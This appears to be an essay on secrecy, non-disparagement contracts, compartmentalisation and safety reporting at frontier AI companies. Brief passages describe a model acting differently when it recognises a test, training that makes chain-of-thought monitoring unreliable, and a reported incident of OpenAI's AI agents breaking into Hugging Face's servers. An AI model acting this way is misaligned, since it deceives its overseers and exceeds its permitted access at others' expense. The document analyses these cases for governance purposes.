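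Neel Nanda confirmed in *Neel Nanda's Shortform*, a series of short posts on LessWrong, that he had signed a non-disparagement agreement when he left Anthropic in mid-2022 after six months there. He had no equity to lose and got a cash payment for signing. Anthropic also paid for an independent lawyer to advise him, which he thought unusual and to the company's credit. Under the non-disparagement clause, which he published, he and Anthropic each promised not to disparage the other, but either could still report a crime or a regulatory breach to the authorities. A separate clause kept the existence of the agreement secret. Anthropic released him from both clauses when he asked.

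This arrangement was much milder than OpenAI's. Someone who turns down severance pay gives up money they have not yet earned, whereas people leaving OpenAI stood to lose what they already had. Nanda said that he was broadly a fan of Anthropic and would consider going back, but in hindsight he thought that he had undervalued his freedom to speak, and had not seriously considered turning the agreement down. The secrecy clause also made the practice hard for anyone else to discover, including people deciding whether to take a job at Anthropic, though neither side may have intended this.

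### The Right to Warn letter

On 4 June 2024, 13 current and former employees of AI developers published the letter *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. Eleven were from OpenAI and two from Google DeepMind. Six signed anonymously, including all four who still worked at OpenAI. The AI researchers Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell endorsed the letter.

The signatories say that AI companies hold a great deal of non-public information about what their systems can do, how well their safeguards work and how large the risks are. The companies have only weak obligations to share this information with governments, and none to share it with civil society. They also have strong financial reasons to avoid oversight, and the signatories do not trust special corporate structures to change that. Until governments oversee the companies effectively, the signatories argue,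 current and former staff are among the few people who can hold the companies to account. But confidentiality agreements stop staff from speaking, and ordinary whistleblower law helps little because it mostly protects people who report illegal acts, and many of the risks in question do not yet involve breaking the law.

They asked the companies to commit to four principles:

1. A company would not make or enforce agreements that forbid criticism over risks, or punish such criticism by interfering with vested equity or other earned benefits.
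2. It would set up a verifiably anonymous way for current and former staff to take concerns to the board, to regulators and to a suitable independent organisation.
3. It would support a culture of open criticism, and let staff raise risks with the public as well as with those bodies, provided they protect trade secrets.
4. It would not retaliate against people who publish confidential information about risks after other processes have failed.

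The last of these is the most contentious, since it would let an employee decide that the company's own process had failed and then give its secrets to a newspaper. The signatories accept that people should not release confidential information unnecessarily, and that employees should try an adequate anonymous process first once one exists. Until then, they say, employees should remain free to go to the public. A company that disliked the fourth principle could therefore make it matter much less by adopting the second and setting up such a process.

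An OpenAI spokesperson responded that the company was proud of its safety record and agreed that "rigorous debate is crucial". The spokesperson also pointed to an anonymous hotline, which AIWI says opened in April, and to a new board-level Safety and Security Committee. Google did not respond to requests for comment.

The letter and its press coverage revealed little about what had gone wrong at OpenAI. Platformer's *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* noted that Kokotajlo made just one specific complaint in the coverage. He said some employees believed that Microsoft had released a version of GPT-4 in its Bing search engine without proper testing, which Microsoft denied at the time. Confidentiality agreements might explain the lack of detail, as Kokotajlo was still bound by the one he signed on joining OpenAI, but it is equally consistent with the signatories having little more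 to tell. The letter is better evidence that some insiders felt unable to speak publicly than of what they would have said.

When Nanda signed a letter asking companies to stop using non-disparagement terms, he was still bound by his own non-disparagement agreement with Anthropic and could not mention it.

### The complaint to the securities regulator

In July 2024 the argument shifted from what companies should allow to what the law already required. Lawyers for one or more anonymous OpenAI whistleblowers wrote to the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which enforces rules against agreements that discourage people from reporting to regulators. The letter, dated 1 July, referred to a formal complaint they had already filed.

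The whistleblowers' law firm alleged four violations in KKC's *Leaked SEC Whistleblower Complaint Challenges OpenAI on Illegal Non-Disclosure Agreements* (2024). It said that OpenAI's non-disparagement clauses made no exception for reporting securities violations to the SEC, and that employees needed the company's consent before disclosing confidential information to federal authorities. Employees also allegedly had to keep the agreements confidential, even though these contained violations, and waive the payments that Congress created to encourage whistleblowers to come forward. The firm asked the SEC to inspect every OpenAI contract with a nondisclosure clause, fine the company for each improper contract, and make it inform past and current staff of their rights and correct its "culture of secrecy".

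If the consent clause worked as the firm says, it was a more serious restriction than a ban on public criticism, because an employee who wanted to tell the government about a danger would first have had to tell the company of her plan. Nanda's agreement with Anthropic, by contrast, expressly allowed reports to the authorities.

Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?* reports that OpenAI insisted its policy had never tried to stop people from going to regulators. OpenAI published its Raising Concerns Policy in October 2024 and expanded it in January 2026. AIWI says the policy explicitly recognises employees' right to report to agencies such as the SEC. The claim that the contracts were illegal came from the law firm, which was arguing for its client, and not from a regulator. AIWI found no public record of whether the SEC acted.

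Five senators wrote to Altman about the agreements in July. On 1 August Grassley (2024), a Republican senator who has campaigned against restrictive contracts for more than a decade, asked him a more useful question: how many times since 2023 had an employee sought OpenAI's permission to disclose something to federal authorities, and had OpenAI granted it? Many refusals would have shown that OpenAI was using the clause to block disclosures, but a count of zero requests would have been less conclusive because such a clause may discourage employees from asking.

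### Secrecy about research

Complaints about secrecy at OpenAI predate the row over its contracts. In 2020 the journalist Karen Hao profiled the company for MIT Technology Review after three days in its office and nearly three dozen interviews. *Any response from OpenAI (or EA in general) about the Technology Review* quotes a passage in which she described a "misalignment" between OpenAI's public claims and its conduct in private. In Argyris's terms, OpenAI's espoused theory differed from its theory-in-use. Hao thought that competition and the need for money had eroded the company's founding ideals of transparency and openness. Many of the people she interviewed insisted on anonymity, either because they were not authorised to speak or because they feared retaliation. Only the fear of retaliation is worrying, since most companies restrict who may talk to reporters.

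A more recent dispute concerns what OpenAI lets its researchers publish. In December 2025 four people told WIRED that the company had become reluctant to release work on the harm AI might do to the economy, and that this had contributed to at least two departures from its economic research team (*OpenAI Staffer Quits, Alleging Company’s Economic Research Is Drifting Into AI Advocacy*). One was Tom Cunningham, who left in September. In a farewell message to colleagues, he described a tension between doing serious research and serving as the company's "de facto advocacy arm".

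eWeek's *OpenAI Researcher Leaves, Accusing Company of Silencing Research* (2025) gives the company's response. Kwon wrote to staff that OpenAI should not avoid hard subjects, but that it was "not just a research institution" and people expected it to take responsibility for the outcomes of the technology it released. Publicly, a spokesperson denied that OpenAI suppressed research and said that the economic team's work had grown since the company hired its first chief economist. Both sides could be right, since a team can publish more papers overall and fewer unwelcome ones. Miles Brundage, OpenAI's former head of policy research, had made a related complaint when he left in October 2024, saying that it had become hard to publish on all the topics that mattered to him.

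Job losses differ from the dangers that safety frameworks cover, and all four sources were anonymous. But the episode illustrates a form of restriction that needs no contract. If an employer declines to publish a researcher's findings, she can still discuss them with colleagues, but governments will not see them.

### The campaign to publish reporting policies

By 2025 the campaigners had turned their attention to the companies' own reporting channels. On 30 July the AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI) asked AI developers to publish their whistleblowing policies. AIWI's *New Campaign Calls on AI Companies to Publish Their Whistleblowing Policies* (2025) lists more than 30 supporting organisations and experts, including Stuart Russell, the Harvard law professor Lawrence Lessig and Transparency International. OpenAI was then the only frontier developer that had published its policy. According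 to AIWI, this was still true in January 2026, although Anthropic had shared details of its policy and promised to publish it.

The campaign asks for two levels of openness. At the first, a company publishes its reporting policy, including who may report, to whom, how it investigates reports and which protections an employee could enforce. At the second, it also publishes results, such as how many reports it received and resolved, how many people complained of retaliation, and what share of those who reported have since left. None of the six developers in the campaign's table in AIWI's *AI Companies* had reached the second level.

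AIWI argues that companies should publish their policies because outsiders cannot judge a policy they have not seen, and job applicants cannot compare companies. It also argues that publishing does a company no harm, because a description of who reads a complaint is not a trade secret. It cites a 2020 George Washington University study of nearly two million internal reports at more than 1,000 listed US companies, which found that firms with more reports had fewer and smaller government fines and lawsuits. This fits Edmondson's finding about drug errors, and the campaign warns against treating a low number of reports as a good sign. However, the association may not be causal, since well-run firms might have both more reports and fewer lawsuits.

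Karl Koch, who founded the initiative, told Transformer in December 2025 that one AI company had sent it a cease-and-desist letter over the campaign, a formal demand to stop or risk legal action. He would not name the company because he was still trying to work with it privately, so his is the only public account of the letter. The company may have objected to something narrower than the campaign's request. According to Transformer, the initiative had been asking the company's employees whether they supported internal whistleblowing channels. If Koch's description is fair, the company was hostile to outsiders asking about its reporting system, but that does not necessarily mean it ignores the people who use it.

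### What the restrictions do inside a company

The Right to Warn signatories complain that confidentiality agreements stop them from voicing concerns "except to the very companies that may be failing to address these issues", so they concede that they may raise concerns inside those companies. Most of the other evidence also concerns disclosure outside the company. The exit agreements applied to people who had left, the complaint to the SEC was about access to regulators, and the economists wanted to publish. None of this evidence shows that engineers were prevented from telling their managers about a failed test.

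A rule about outsiders can still reduce what people hear inside the company, because former colleagues are outsiders too. When a safety researcher resigns because she thinks the company ignored a danger, those who stay might learn a lot from her reasons, but a non-disparagement agreement stops her from giving them after she has left. According to *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI*, a post on LessWrong, the secrecy clause also kept many current employees from realising that the agreements existed. Employees who have seen how the company treats leavers may also decide to be agreeable well before they leave, though no one has measured how often this happens.

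Many of the current and former insiders AIWI interviewed did not know about or understand their company's internal reporting system. One respondent to its anonymous survey found it uncomfortable even to ask about the procedures, and another expected "subtle, indirect consequences rather than overt retaliation like termination". A former insider said that managers would automatically learn who had taken the training on whistleblowing. These answers resemble what Milliken and colleagues heard from their business students, few of whom mentioned losing a job or a promotion. But AIWI does not say how many people it interviewed or name their employers, and people who talk to a whistleblowing charity are probably more worried than their colleagues.

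OpenAI's staff could, however, disagree with its leaders in front of one another, at least about pay and publication and at least when the matter was already public or the critic was leaving. Staff complained once they knew about the equity clause, and Altman and other executives answered questions about it at a staff meeting on 22 May 2024, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Leaders Address Staff Concerns Over Equity, Johansson* (2024). Cunningham put his criticism in a message to colleagues, and Kwon replied to the staff. These episodes do not show whether a junior researcher worried about an unreleased model could do the same.

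### What remains of the practices of 2024

OpenAI has stopped threatening to cancel vested equity, the practice that caused the most anger, and its standard exit papers no longer forbid criticism. Whether everyone who signed the earlier agreement is now free to criticise the company is less clear. AIWI cites an estimate that more than 500 people may have signed, of whom five have said publicly that OpenAI released them. Most of the others may have seen no reason to announce their release, but anyone still bound by the agreement may be unable to say so, so outsiders can't tell from someone's silence whether they are free. *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI* proposed that former employees who are free post a comment saying so, and that readers draw their own conclusions about those who don't.

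The exception for mutual agreements also stands, and the uncertainty over share sales remains because OpenAI still has discretion over them. When Vox asked whether the company would exclude critics from tender offers, a spokesperson said only that former employees had historically been able to sell at the same price wherever they worked, and that the company did not expect this to change.

Anthropic's 2024 promise remains the clearest. According to AIWI, Anthropic was the only developer to get full marks in the January 2026 edition of the Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index for stating that no such agreement can prevent safety-related whistleblowing. OpenAI and Google each got seven out of ten. Meta and xAI got zero because they had disclosed no protection of this kind.

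Meta still enforces an agreement against Sarah Wynn-Williams, a prominent critic and former director of public policy at Facebook. She published a book about the company in 2025, and Meta used an arbitration clause in her contract to stop her from promoting it. The Future of Life Institute notes that a British member of parliament said she faced a fine of $50,000 for each breach. Meta responded that she had signed the agreement voluntarily. People who work on Meta's models can see what happened to her, although her book is not about the safety of frontier models.

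Ordinary confidentiality agreements, which the signatories of the 2024 open letter named as the main obstacle to disclosure, remain in force across the industry. OpenAI's current policy exempts legally protected disclosures, so what an employee can safely tell outsiders depends largely on what the law covers.

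## The view that restricting information is itself a safety measure

Campaigners mostly see secrecy at AI companies as a way of avoiding criticism, but security specialists worry more about theft. They think a company that let all its staff's knowledge circulate freely would be taking a safety risk, even if this helped internal debate. If they are right, some barriers that look like examples of the tribal knowledge paradox are worth having.

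### What a thief would gain

A model's weights are the numbers it learns in training, and anyone with a copy of them and enough computing power can run the model. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) note in *International AI Safety Report 2026* that several companies added safeguards to models they released in 2025, because testing could not rule out that the models would give novices meaningful help in developing biological weapons. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) warns that someone who obtained the weights could remove a model's safeguards and redistribute it at scale. The developer could not get those copies back, even if it stopped offering the model to its own customers.

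*Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a study for the American research institute RAND, argues that a stolen training technique can be worth more than a stolen model, because the thief can use it on every model they build afterwards. Between 2012 and 2023, better methods halved the computing power needed for a given level of performance about every eight months. At that rate, a rival who stole two years' worth of methods could match a model with an eighth of the computing power. Some techniques also take few resources to apply to models that anyone can download, so a small group could use them without training a model from scratch.

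Some safety findings are dangerous to share. Suppose a tester discovers a prompt that makes a model give accurate instructions for growing a pathogen. Her colleagues need the prompt to fix the problem, but until they fix it, circulating her report more widely gives more people the means to exploit it.

This argument is strong for weights and dangerous findings, but weaker for everything else a developer would like to keep secret. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues take no position on which methods companies should keep secret, and they call it "highly contested" whether society loses when general improvements spread. The company that invented a method usually loses money when it spreads, even if society doesn't lose, so it has a motive to describe an ordinary trade secret as a hazard.

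### Insiders and the need to know

Much of the danger comes from people who already work at the company. RAND's 2024 study of weights found 38 ways to attack them, according to Irregular's *Securing AI Model Weights*. The later study lists 44 ways to steal methods. Six are new, such as approaching former employees and drawing secrets out of people in conversation, and they exist because people can remember methods. The 20 experts who advised Brass-Gershovich and colleagues were most worried about human intelligence gathering, which includes bribery, blackmail, job applicants sent by a rival, and employees who say too much at a conference.

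Prosecutors have charged engineers at two frontier developers. A grand jury indicted Linwei Ding of Google on charges of stealing trade secrets about AI while secretly working for two companies in China, according to the U.S. Attorney's Office, Northern District of California, in *Chinese National Residing In California Arrested For Theft*. In October 2026 federal agents arrested Abdulrahman Alfozan, then an OpenAI engineer, and charged him with hiding a recorder in an executive conference room. AsiaOne's *OpenAI employees warned about operational security lapses for years, sources say* (2026) adds that, according to a court filing, he had used an internal AI tool to find documents about executives' visits to Saudi Arabia. The claims against Alfozan are still allegations. As prosecutors described them, neither case involved copying a model's weights, but both involved the kind of access that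 any employee might have.

The usual defence against leaks is compartmentalisation, which limits information about a project to people cleared for it. If 50 people know a method, and each has a one in a thousand chance of leaking it in a given year, the chance that at least one of them does is 1 − 0.999⁵⁰, or about 5%. With 3,000 people, it is about 95%. The one in a thousand figure is invented, and real employees are not equally risky, but the risk of a leak still depends heavily on how many people know the secret.

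Brass-Gershovich and colleagues call compartmentalisation the central principle for protecting methods. They describe five levels of security, each designed to stop a stronger attacker than the last.

| Level | Attacker it should stop | Attacker's resources, at most | Effect on daily work |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs | One person for several days, $1,000 | Minimal |
| 2 | Professional hackers trying their luck | One person for several weeks, $10,000 | Minimal |
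| 3 | Crime syndicates and insiders | Ten people for several months, $1 million (insiders have less money but more access) | Noticeable |
| 4 | Leading state agencies on a routine operation | 100 people for a year, $10 million | Likely to reshape how the company operates |
| 5 | The most capable states on a top priority | 1,000 people for years, $1 billion | Likely to reshape how the company operates |

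A company that wants to stop a disgruntled researcher needs at least level 3, where staff also start to notice the restrictions. At levels 4 and 5, staff might work in isolated facilities, undergo government-style vetting and accept limits on their travel and communication.

Developers have promised some of this. In the security statement for OpenAI for Countries, its programme of partnerships with governments, OpenAI lists insider threats among the risks it will keep spending to counter. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes a developer that promises "internal compartmentalization" of its training environments, code and model parameters, but only once it sees evidence that its models are proficient at specified threats. The review gave that developer's framework no marks for quantitative security thresholds because the framework had none.

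A company can protect its model weights without restricting many conversations. The weights are stored on servers, and the company can require two people to approve access to them, as Anthropic announced when it released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. Methods are scattered across code, chat messages and people's memories, so protecting them means restricting who talks to whom. Those restrictions are the part of security most likely to interfere with safety reporting.

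### Tenting at OpenAI

In July 2025, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had been tightening security since the previous summer (summarised in SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI tightens internal security amid fears of IP theft*, 2025). The company sped up this work after January, when the Chinese company DeepSeek released a model that OpenAI believed had copied its own. OpenAI compartmentalised sensitive projects into "tents", a system it called tenting. Only people "read in" to a project could see its code and data or take part in conversations about it.

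The company applied this to o1, a model it developed in 2024 under the codename Strawberry. Only staff with clearance for Strawberry could discuss it in shared office space, according to McKay's *Inside OpenAI's Security Lockdown*. Design & Reuse adds that they had to check that a colleague was in the same tent before talking to them. "It got very tight – you either had everything or nothing," one person told the Financial Times. City AM's *OpenAI’s security crackdown signals new AI battle* reports that the arrangement frustrated some teams and slowed collaboration. OpenAI later loosened it. The person who spoke to the Financial Times said that more people were being briefed on the things they needed, without being briefed on others.

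A week after the Financial Times report, Calvin French-Owen published a more relaxed account of the company. He had worked there as an engineer from May 2024 to June 2025, helped launch its coding agent Codex, and left without a grievance. In *Reflections on OpenAI* (2025), he calls it "a very secretive place", where he couldn't tell anyone in detail what he was working on. Gizmodo's *A Top Engineer Reveals OpenAI’s Culture of Secrets and Chaos* takes this to mean that he couldn't tell people outside the company. Inside OpenAI, nearly all communication took place on the chat system Slack, where workspaces had different permissions. The company guarded its revenue and spending figures more closely than most things. He regularly read news about OpenAI in the press before the company had told its own staff.

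The OpenAI that French-Owen describes had few internal barriers. Researchers started projects without asking permission, and engineers moved between teams at a day's notice. Three or four prototypes of Codex existed before the company decided to launch one. This duplication might have happened because people didn't know what others were doing, although he presents it as a result of how much freedom they had.

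He also mentions that OpenAI kept its code in one giant repository. According to a Reuters investigation carried by AsiaOne, some employees had warned since before ChatGPT launched in late 2022 that anyone with access to the code could see the technical details of many projects, including sensitive ones unrelated to their own work. The repository was once confusing enough to discourage snooping, but AI agents can now search it. A company could therefore forbid engineers to discuss a project and still leave much of its code where they could read it.

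OpenAI replied that it keeps much of its most sensitive work in separate repositories with strict access controls, and that its main repository does not contain its models' weights. In August 2026 Thibault Sottiaux, a senior executive, moved a quarter of OpenAI's production engineers to work on security, one of the sources said. Will DePue, a researcher who resigned in April, wrote that AI leaders "can't sacrifice velocity for security" because the competition is so intense.

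These employees were concerned that information flowed too freely to be safe. Treating every barrier between teams as a symptom of the paradox would mean treating the safety measure they wanted as part of the problem.

### What a compartment does to a safety concern

Suppose a researcher on a tented project notices that a new model behaves differently when it seems to recognise a test. The person best able to judge whether this matters works on another project. She can't tell him what she saw until she knows he has clearance, and getting it for him may require approval from a manager who would rather not deal with the problem. If she tells him anyway, she has broken a security rule, and the company can discipline her for that without discussing her concern.

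A specialist outside the project can't ask about a problem in work he knows nothing about, and to managers his silence looks the same as approval. The structural secrecy that Vaughan described at NASA grew out of specialisation and paperwork. A tent, which limits a project to approved staff, adds a deliberate barrier that can also shut out the people who answer a safety hotline.

Secrecy can also help internal reporting. Executives who expect their memos to leak to the press will put fewer of their worries in writing and send them to fewer people. French-Owen's experience of reading company news in the press suggests that OpenAI had some reason to expect this. If staff trusted one another to keep things inside the company, they might argue more openly. This is a good argument for keeping information from outsiders, but it gives little support to restricting information between teams. The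 case for internal restrictions depends on the danger from insiders, and has to be strong enough to justify their effect on people like the researcher.

### Oak Ridge

Richard Feynman had seen how badly restricting information can go wrong about forty years before he investigated Challenger. In his 1975 talk "Los Alamos from Below", he described the wartime plant at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, which separated uranium for the first atomic bombs. The Army kept the plant apart from Los Alamos, where physicists were designing the weapon. Senior people at Oak Ridge knew they were separating uranium but not how the bomb worked, and the workers under them did not know what they were making.

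Emilio Segrè, a physicist at Los Alamos, insisted on visiting to make sure the plant was testing its uranium correctly. There he saw men wheeling a large container of green liquid, which was uranium nitrate dissolved in water. He asked whether they would handle it the same way once they had purified it, and they saw no reason not to. The Army knew roughly how much uranium a bomb needed, and assumed there was no danger because the plant would never have that much in one place. But water slows neutrons, and slow neutrons are much better at splitting the kind of uranium the plant was concentrating, so a far smaller amount can start a chain reaction in water. The reaction could give everyone nearby a fatal dose of radiation, though it would not explode like a bomb.

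Physicists at Los Alamos worked out how much material was safe to keep together, and Feynman went to Oak Ridge to explain. Robert Oppenheimer, who ran Los Alamos, had told him that if the Army refused to let him explain, he should say Los Alamos could not accept responsibility for the plant's safety unless the plant's staff knew how the process worked. The officer in charge thought for a few minutes and agreed. Feynman told the staff about neutrons, and they redesigned the plant.

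Feynman was a gifted storyteller recalling events from three decades earlier, so he may have embellished the details. But the story illustrates a failure that most reforms of safety reporting would not address. The workers at Oak Ridge could not have reported the danger, even to an anonymous hotline, because the information they needed to recognise it was restricted to other people. Nobody was afraid to speak up, and no manager suppressed a warning.

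Something similar could happen at an AI developer. One team might check a model for bad intentions by reading the reasoning it writes before it answers, while another team, on a project the first has no clearance for, has been rewarding the model for reasoning that looks harmless. The first team would keep reporting good results, unaware that its test no longer revealed much about the model's intentions.

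The analogy is limited because physicists could calculate a safe quantity of uranium, and someone who knew both facts would have seen the danger at once. At an AI developer, a person with every clearance might still be unsure whether a model is safe. Sharing information would reduce what staff don't know, but the scientific uncertainty would remain.

### Clearing safety staff across projects

Oak Ridge also suggests a compromise. The Army only had to tell the workers how neutrons behave in water, not how to build a bomb, and Segrè spotted the problem because he had enough access to combine information from the two sites. An AI developer could likewise divide access by purpose, limiting engineers to their own projects and clearing a small safety staff for all of them.

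Giving five safety reviewers clearance for every project would add little to the risk of a leak from any one project. In the earlier calculation, adding them to the 50 people who know a method raises the yearly chance of a leak from 4.9% to 5.4%. It could also reveal many more dangerous interactions between projects. A company with ten projects has 45 pairs that might interact dangerously, and a reviewer with clearance for all ten can compare every pair, while an engineer with clearance for two can compare only one.

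A security officer could fairly object that giving reviewers access to every project makes the worst case worse. A bribed reviewer could give away ten projects where a bribed engineer could give away one, and a foreign intelligence service would know whom to approach. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues advise companies to reduce the number of people with complete knowledge, and these reviewers would increase it. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (2026) also warns that internal AI models increase the harm a malicious insider can do.

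Dividing the information would meet part of this objection. A reviewer may need to know that a team rewarded a model for harmless-looking reasoning, and to see the test results, but not need the code that would let a rival copy the method. She would still need the right to ask for more when something looked odd, and at least one person with clearance to discuss it with. People who receive formal reports would need the same.

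OpenAI's later adjustment to tenting moved in this direction by giving people access to what they needed without opening whole projects. But the accounts of tenting include no mention of standing clearance for safety staff, and reviewers without it would have struggled during the "everything or nothing" period.

The way a company organises its safety staff also affects what they can see. In August 2026, TNW's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* repeated a Financial Times report that OpenAI had shut down its Preparedness team and given areas such as biology and cybersecurity to senior staff in existing teams. OpenAI denied disbanding the team and said that the research leaders for cybersecurity, for biological and chemical risks and for AI self-improvement all report to Saachi Jain, its head of safety. Assessors who work in existing teams may find it easier to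 see those teams' restricted work, but they could lose sight of other teams' work. Jain might be able to combine what they find, but that would depend on her own access, which OpenAI's reply did not address.

### Secrecy against theft and secrecy against embarrassment

A company can cite security to hide information that is merely embarrassing. Outsiders rarely know its motives, but they can examine which information its rules restrict.

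A rule against theft should protect information that would help somebody build, steal or misuse a model. A ban on criticism goes further, because the opinion that a company is moving too fast wouldn't help anyone do those things. Staff at Google DeepMind in London object to such a ban. Wilkins (2026), in *Google Staffers Say They're Being Silenced From Telling the Public the Truth*, relays a Washington Post report that many had to sign a non-disparagement agreement to get their jobs. Dozens joined an internal discussion of the agreement, and some compared it to George Orwell's *1984*. It is unclear whether Google would or could enforce it, but one employee thought its purpose was "to basically intimidate people" either way. Staff could still criticise the rule to one another, as OpenAI's staff did with their exit terms.

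Genuine security rules should apply to good news as well as bad. If staff may publicize a new technique but may not mention that it made a safety test less reliable, the company is protecting its image. The rules should also allow disclosure to people who can keep a secret, such as the board or an evaluator under a confidentiality agreement. When a company redacts an evaluator's report, the test for each deletion is whether an attacker could have used the removed information.

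A company's priorities are also evidence of its motives. OpenAI had departing staff promise never to criticise it during years when, according to the employees in AsiaOne, far too many people had access to its code. A company mainly worried about theft might have restricted that access first. However, a contract is easy to write, while reorganising a code base slows down everyone who uses it, so the order may reflect convenience more than motive. French-Owen attributes the secrecy he saw to the constant scrutiny of OpenAI from the press and social media, and does not mention spies.

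These tests are hard to apply when a document is both sensitive and embarrassing, as the results of a failed safety test may well be. OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, may be such a case. *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers accused of sharing confidential company information* (Sinkewicz, 2026) cites a Wall Street Journal report that they had allegedly shared confidential information with an outside AI safety organisation. According to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), OpenAI said that they had "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information" and that the decision had nothing to do with safety concerns or speaking out.

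The researchers disagreed. Korbak said the company told him the reason was how he had communicated with METR, a nonprofit evaluator. OpenAI itself had brought in METR to investigate an incident in which OpenAI's AI agents broke into the servers of another company, Hugging Face. Korbak said talking to METR was his job. In a letter to OpenAI's safety oversight groups, the researchers said Balesni had removed sensitive details from material before sharing it.

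OpenAI has not given details of the shared material, though they would do much to settle the dispute. OpenAI's explanation would look much stronger if the material contained methods that a rival could use, and the researchers' explanation would if it contained only findings that METR was already entitled to see. Even if OpenAI was right about the breach, colleagues who don't know exactly what the three did wrong may decide it is safest to tell evaluators as little as possible.

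## The developers' view that everyday discussion carries safety concerns

The developers answer their critics by saying that staff raise most safety concerns during ordinary work, and that this is usually the best way to raise them. On this view, contracts and hotlines matter only in exceptional cases, and a researcher who says in a meeting that a test result looks wrong has already used the main reporting system. The argument deserves serious consideration, partly because it starts from the same observation as Bertain's paradox, that the people doing the work know things nobody else does.

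### Why OpenAI prefers conversation

OpenAI's *Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) has different rules for misconduct and safety concerns. Staff may report misconduct, such as fraud or harassment, by whichever route they find most comfortable. According to the policy, safety concerns are often best raised in normal research, product, launch and policy discussions, because judging them "can be a high context endeavor". Anyone who feels uncomfortable doing that, or thinks an issue needs more attention, can go to the compliance team or use an anonymous hotline.

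"High context" means that a person needs a lot of background to judge the concern. Suppose an engineer notices that a new version of a model refuses 88% of dangerous requests, when the previous version refused 97%. The safeguards may have got worse, or somebody may have added harder questions to the test, changed the program that marks the answers, or tested an unfinished copy of the model. The colleague who ran the test could probably say which in five minutes. Someone answering a hotline would have to find that colleague and would struggle to judge her explanation.

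OpenAI's formal route has the same difficulty. In a misconduct case, an investigator can gather documents, interview people and decide whether somebody broke a rule. But there may be no rule about whether 88% is good enough, so the compliance team reviews safety concerns with subject-matter experts.

Conversation is also a good way to share tacit knowledge. An engineer who can't describe her unease on a form can still show a colleague three transcripts, and he might know what to test next.

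The argument's weakness is that the person with the most context often has a stake in the answer. The engineer who built a safeguard may be the best judge of it, but she may also be as optimistic about it as Rocketdyne's engineers were about their engines. The people on the teleconference before the Challenger launch also had a lot of context, and the launch still went ahead.

OpenAI asks staff who disagree with a decision to consider whether the people who made it had good intentions, reasoned soundly and debated it meaningfully. If so, "disagreement alone does not mean something has gone wrong". This is reasonable, because no company could function if staff complained every time they lost an argument. But an engineer who wasn't at the meeting can't judge the quality of the debate unless she can see the information the participants had.

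### What staff can read

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* lets any employee request a summary of the test results for a new frontier model and of the Safety Advisory Group's recommendation, "subject to certain limits for highly sensitive information". Staff test each new frontier model before release and report the results to the group, a staff body that reviews evidence about risk. The group can conclude that the model has or has not crossed a danger threshold, or ask for more research. It also assesses the safeguards and makes a recommendation, and OpenAI's leadership makes the final decision.

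This right is valuable because an engineer could compare the group's recommendation with what the leadership did and ask about any difference. But she has to know there is something to ask for. Someone else also writes the summary and might leave out the odd detail she would have noticed, which is how Vaughan thought information got lost in NASA's reviews. The exception for sensitive information will probably apply most often to the most dangerous capabilities, where a second opinion would be most useful.

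In August, Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that OpenAI was revising the framework after Astra, an unreleased model, neared a critical threshold for hacking ability. Whether OpenAI keeps the right to a summary in the revision is a fair test of how much it wants its staff to have informed discussions. OpenAI's separate *Frontier Governance Framework*, from May 2026, which it wrote to comply with Californian and European law, lists "employee escalation" among the ways it detects safety incidents but does not include the right to a summary.

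Anthropic asks its staff for criticism. Under its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version effective 8 July, the company's experts draft each risk report and then seek comments from colleagues on weak methods, gaps in the analysis and missing evidence. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the policy, receive these comments with the report when they decide whether to approve it. They must then send the report, their decision and the comments to the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, so a researcher's objection can reach the directors even if both executives reject it.

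For the concerns it covers, this is better than a chat or a hotline, because experts discuss the substance and the objections are in writing. But risk reports mostly cover models that Anthropic has already deployed, so an objection will often come too late to affect that model's launch, although it could influence the next one. The policy also doesn't require anyone to answer the comments.

The July version also reduced what most staff can read. Anthropic had promised to show the unredacted reports to everyone with regular clearance. It now promises to show them to at least 200 employees and to give everyone else with regular clearance a minimally redacted copy. The company explained that some information might be important to the risk assessment but too sensitive to share so widely, especially as the company grows. It still relies on the employees who see the full report to object if the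 public version leaves out too much. Two hundred readers are probably enough to catch a bad omission, as long as Anthropic doesn't choose only people who are unlikely to object.

Written commitments on governance are weaker across the industry. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* scored twelve developers' frameworks against practices from industries such as aviation and nuclear power, and the median score for risk governance was 20%. A developer that adopted the best practice of each of its peers would have scored 75%. The reviewers suggested that the frameworks may currently be more useful for improving risk management inside a company than for holding it to account from outside, which gives some support to the developers' view. However, they scored only what the companies had written, and staff at a company with a thin framework may still talk to one another often.

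### An Anthropic employee's account

In 2024, members of an online forum asked how Anthropic's anonymous line for reporting breaches of its Responsible Scaling Policy worked. An employee replied that in practice they would just post the concern in whichever company chat channel seemed most appropriate. Colleagues occasionally did this with minor queries, and the employee was very confident that Anthropic would welcome more serious ones too. The channel would usually be open, but for compartmentalised work it might be private, and an employee without access could message the team's leader. The employee would also have felt comfortable taking a criticism of Dario Amodei, the chief executive, or his sister Daniela, the president, directly to either of them.

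To answer the question, the employee looked up the formal procedure, and had to search for the link because they had forgotten its name. They then added alternative names so that colleagues could find it more easily. Forgetting the link is understandable, since people who are happy to speak openly have little reason to remember how to do so anonymously.

But employees also need some knowledge to use the informal route. A new employee would need to know which channel to use, which team leader to message, and whether colleagues really did welcome awkward questions. The developers are relying on tribal knowledge to pass on tribal knowledge, so their system will work best for employees who already know how the company works.

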